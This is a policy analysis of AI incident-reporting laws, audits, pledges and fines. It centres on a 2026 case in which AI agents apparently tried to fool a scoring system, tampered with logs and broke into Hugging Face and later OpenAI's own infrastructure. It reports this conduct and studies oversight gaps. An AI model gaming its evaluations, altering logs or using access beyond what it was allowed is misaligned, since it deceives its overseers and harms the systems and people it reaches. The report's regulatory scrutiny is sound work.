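|---|---|
| Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No sign of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no known death or injury |
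| A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this | Arguably |

The third part would have covered the breach if it didn't require a death or injury. Amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to the California Legislature. Only the fourth part leaves much room for argument. The agents tried to fool the scoring system and tamper with logs, and ExploitGym presumably wasn't designed to make them do so. But OpenAI could reply that cheating on a test doesn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

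SB 53 probably did not require a report, though this is unsettled. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (Office of California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) calls it "unclear" whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold, and adds that much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary reports. The developer is also the first to decide whether an incident counts, so even mandatory reporting starts with a self-assessment.

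The Illinois law closely follows California's definitions and probably has the same gap. The EU code is better on paper because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one has been hurt. However, an American prototype might fall outside the Act.

OpenAI invited METR to conduct an investigation that no law could compel. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who was under contract to METR, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Goyal and colleagues, the team had six days on site and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model. OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

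OpenAI also chose the period the investigators studied, 7 to 13 July, and they mostly kept to it. They did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or the company's plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main source on the warning signs and the remedy.

The investigation was still useful because readers can rely on the outside report for what the agents did that week, though not for why OpenAI's training produced such agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the outside report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37. METR took no payment. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's opening statement, which says that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the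 text points out.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says investigators would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, and interviews with staff. The work could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report proposed that the law require companies to submit to such an investigation after any sufficiently serious incident, with access like that of American air crash investigators. Among existing rules, Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes closest, since it lets officials appoint experts and demand access to a model.

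### Proposals and pledges

In July 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), larger developers would have more duties, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal audit requirement could replace stronger state rules. A strong requirement would extend audits to every large American developer.

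After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pushed to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, AB 1, in California on 7 December. It would make the state assign evaluators to work inside large developers, so that a company could no longer choose who assesses it. None of the enacted American laws does this. Bauer-Kahan's office lists several other changes to SB 53:

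- Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, and the definition would cover the past summer's losses of control.
- They would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to disclose information about an incident.
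- The strictest duties would apply to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever their revenue.

The power to order disclosure would help only after the office had heard of an incident, so it depends on the broader duty to report. The evaluators could also tell the office about incidents that a company chose not to report.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House they would hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

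These auditors would start a year before the ones in Illinois. But the pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep it by signing a contract on December 31. The companies choose their own auditors and write the internal standards, and committees of their own boards review compliance. If an auditor found the 2.3, the pledge would not by itself oblige the company to tell the government.

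### What a false report costs

A large developer that breaks California's SB 53 faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The act sets no fine for smaller developers. In Illinois the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). New York has the same limits. The EU can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

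For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, $1 million is what it takes in every 53 minutes. The table shows how many violations it would take for the expected fine to outweigh the $200 million that the company in the pathogen example gains by hiding the 2.3, if the authorities always imposed the maximum:

| Law | If detection is certain | If the chance of detection is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| California | 201 | 2,001 |
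| New York, Illinois | 68 | 668 |
| EU | 1, if the company's revenue is above $6.7 billion | 1, if its revenue is above $67 billion |

Hiding one trial amounts to far fewer than 68 violations, let alone 201. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a false report that stays online for a year counts as one violation or many. Even under the $10 million limit in the earlier version of the bill, it would have taken 21 violations to deter a company if detection were certain. Only the European fine is large enough to deter a big company, provided the Commission has a good chance of finding out.

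Companies have reasons besides fines to be honest. A proven lie would damage a developer's reputation and help anyone who later sued it, which might cost far more than the fine. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and losing European customers could cost more than a fine of 3 per cent of revenue. But these deterrents still depend on somebody discovering the omission. California's attorney general would have to decide whether a case worth $1 million justified a long investigation of a company with excellent lawyers.

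The table lists the laws that place duties on developers. It leaves out California's two laws regulating auditors, as well as all proposals and pledges.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Commission can enforce since August 2026 |
| Who produces the evidence | Developer | Developer | Developer, then an auditor it hires | Developer and outside evaluators, plus officials or their experts if they investigate |
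| What the developer must disclose | Its framework and summaries of its assessments | Much the same, plus registration | Much the same as California, plus an audit summary and redacted report | A detailed model report with some samples, and further documents or model access on demand |
| Who receives it | Public. Emergency office for internal models and incidents | Public. Financial services department for internal models and incidents | Public. Emergency agency for internal models, and with the attorney general for audits and incidents | Mainly the AI Office |
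| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who judges the model's safety | Developer | Developer | Developer. The auditor judges compliance | Developer first, but the Commission can overrule it |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
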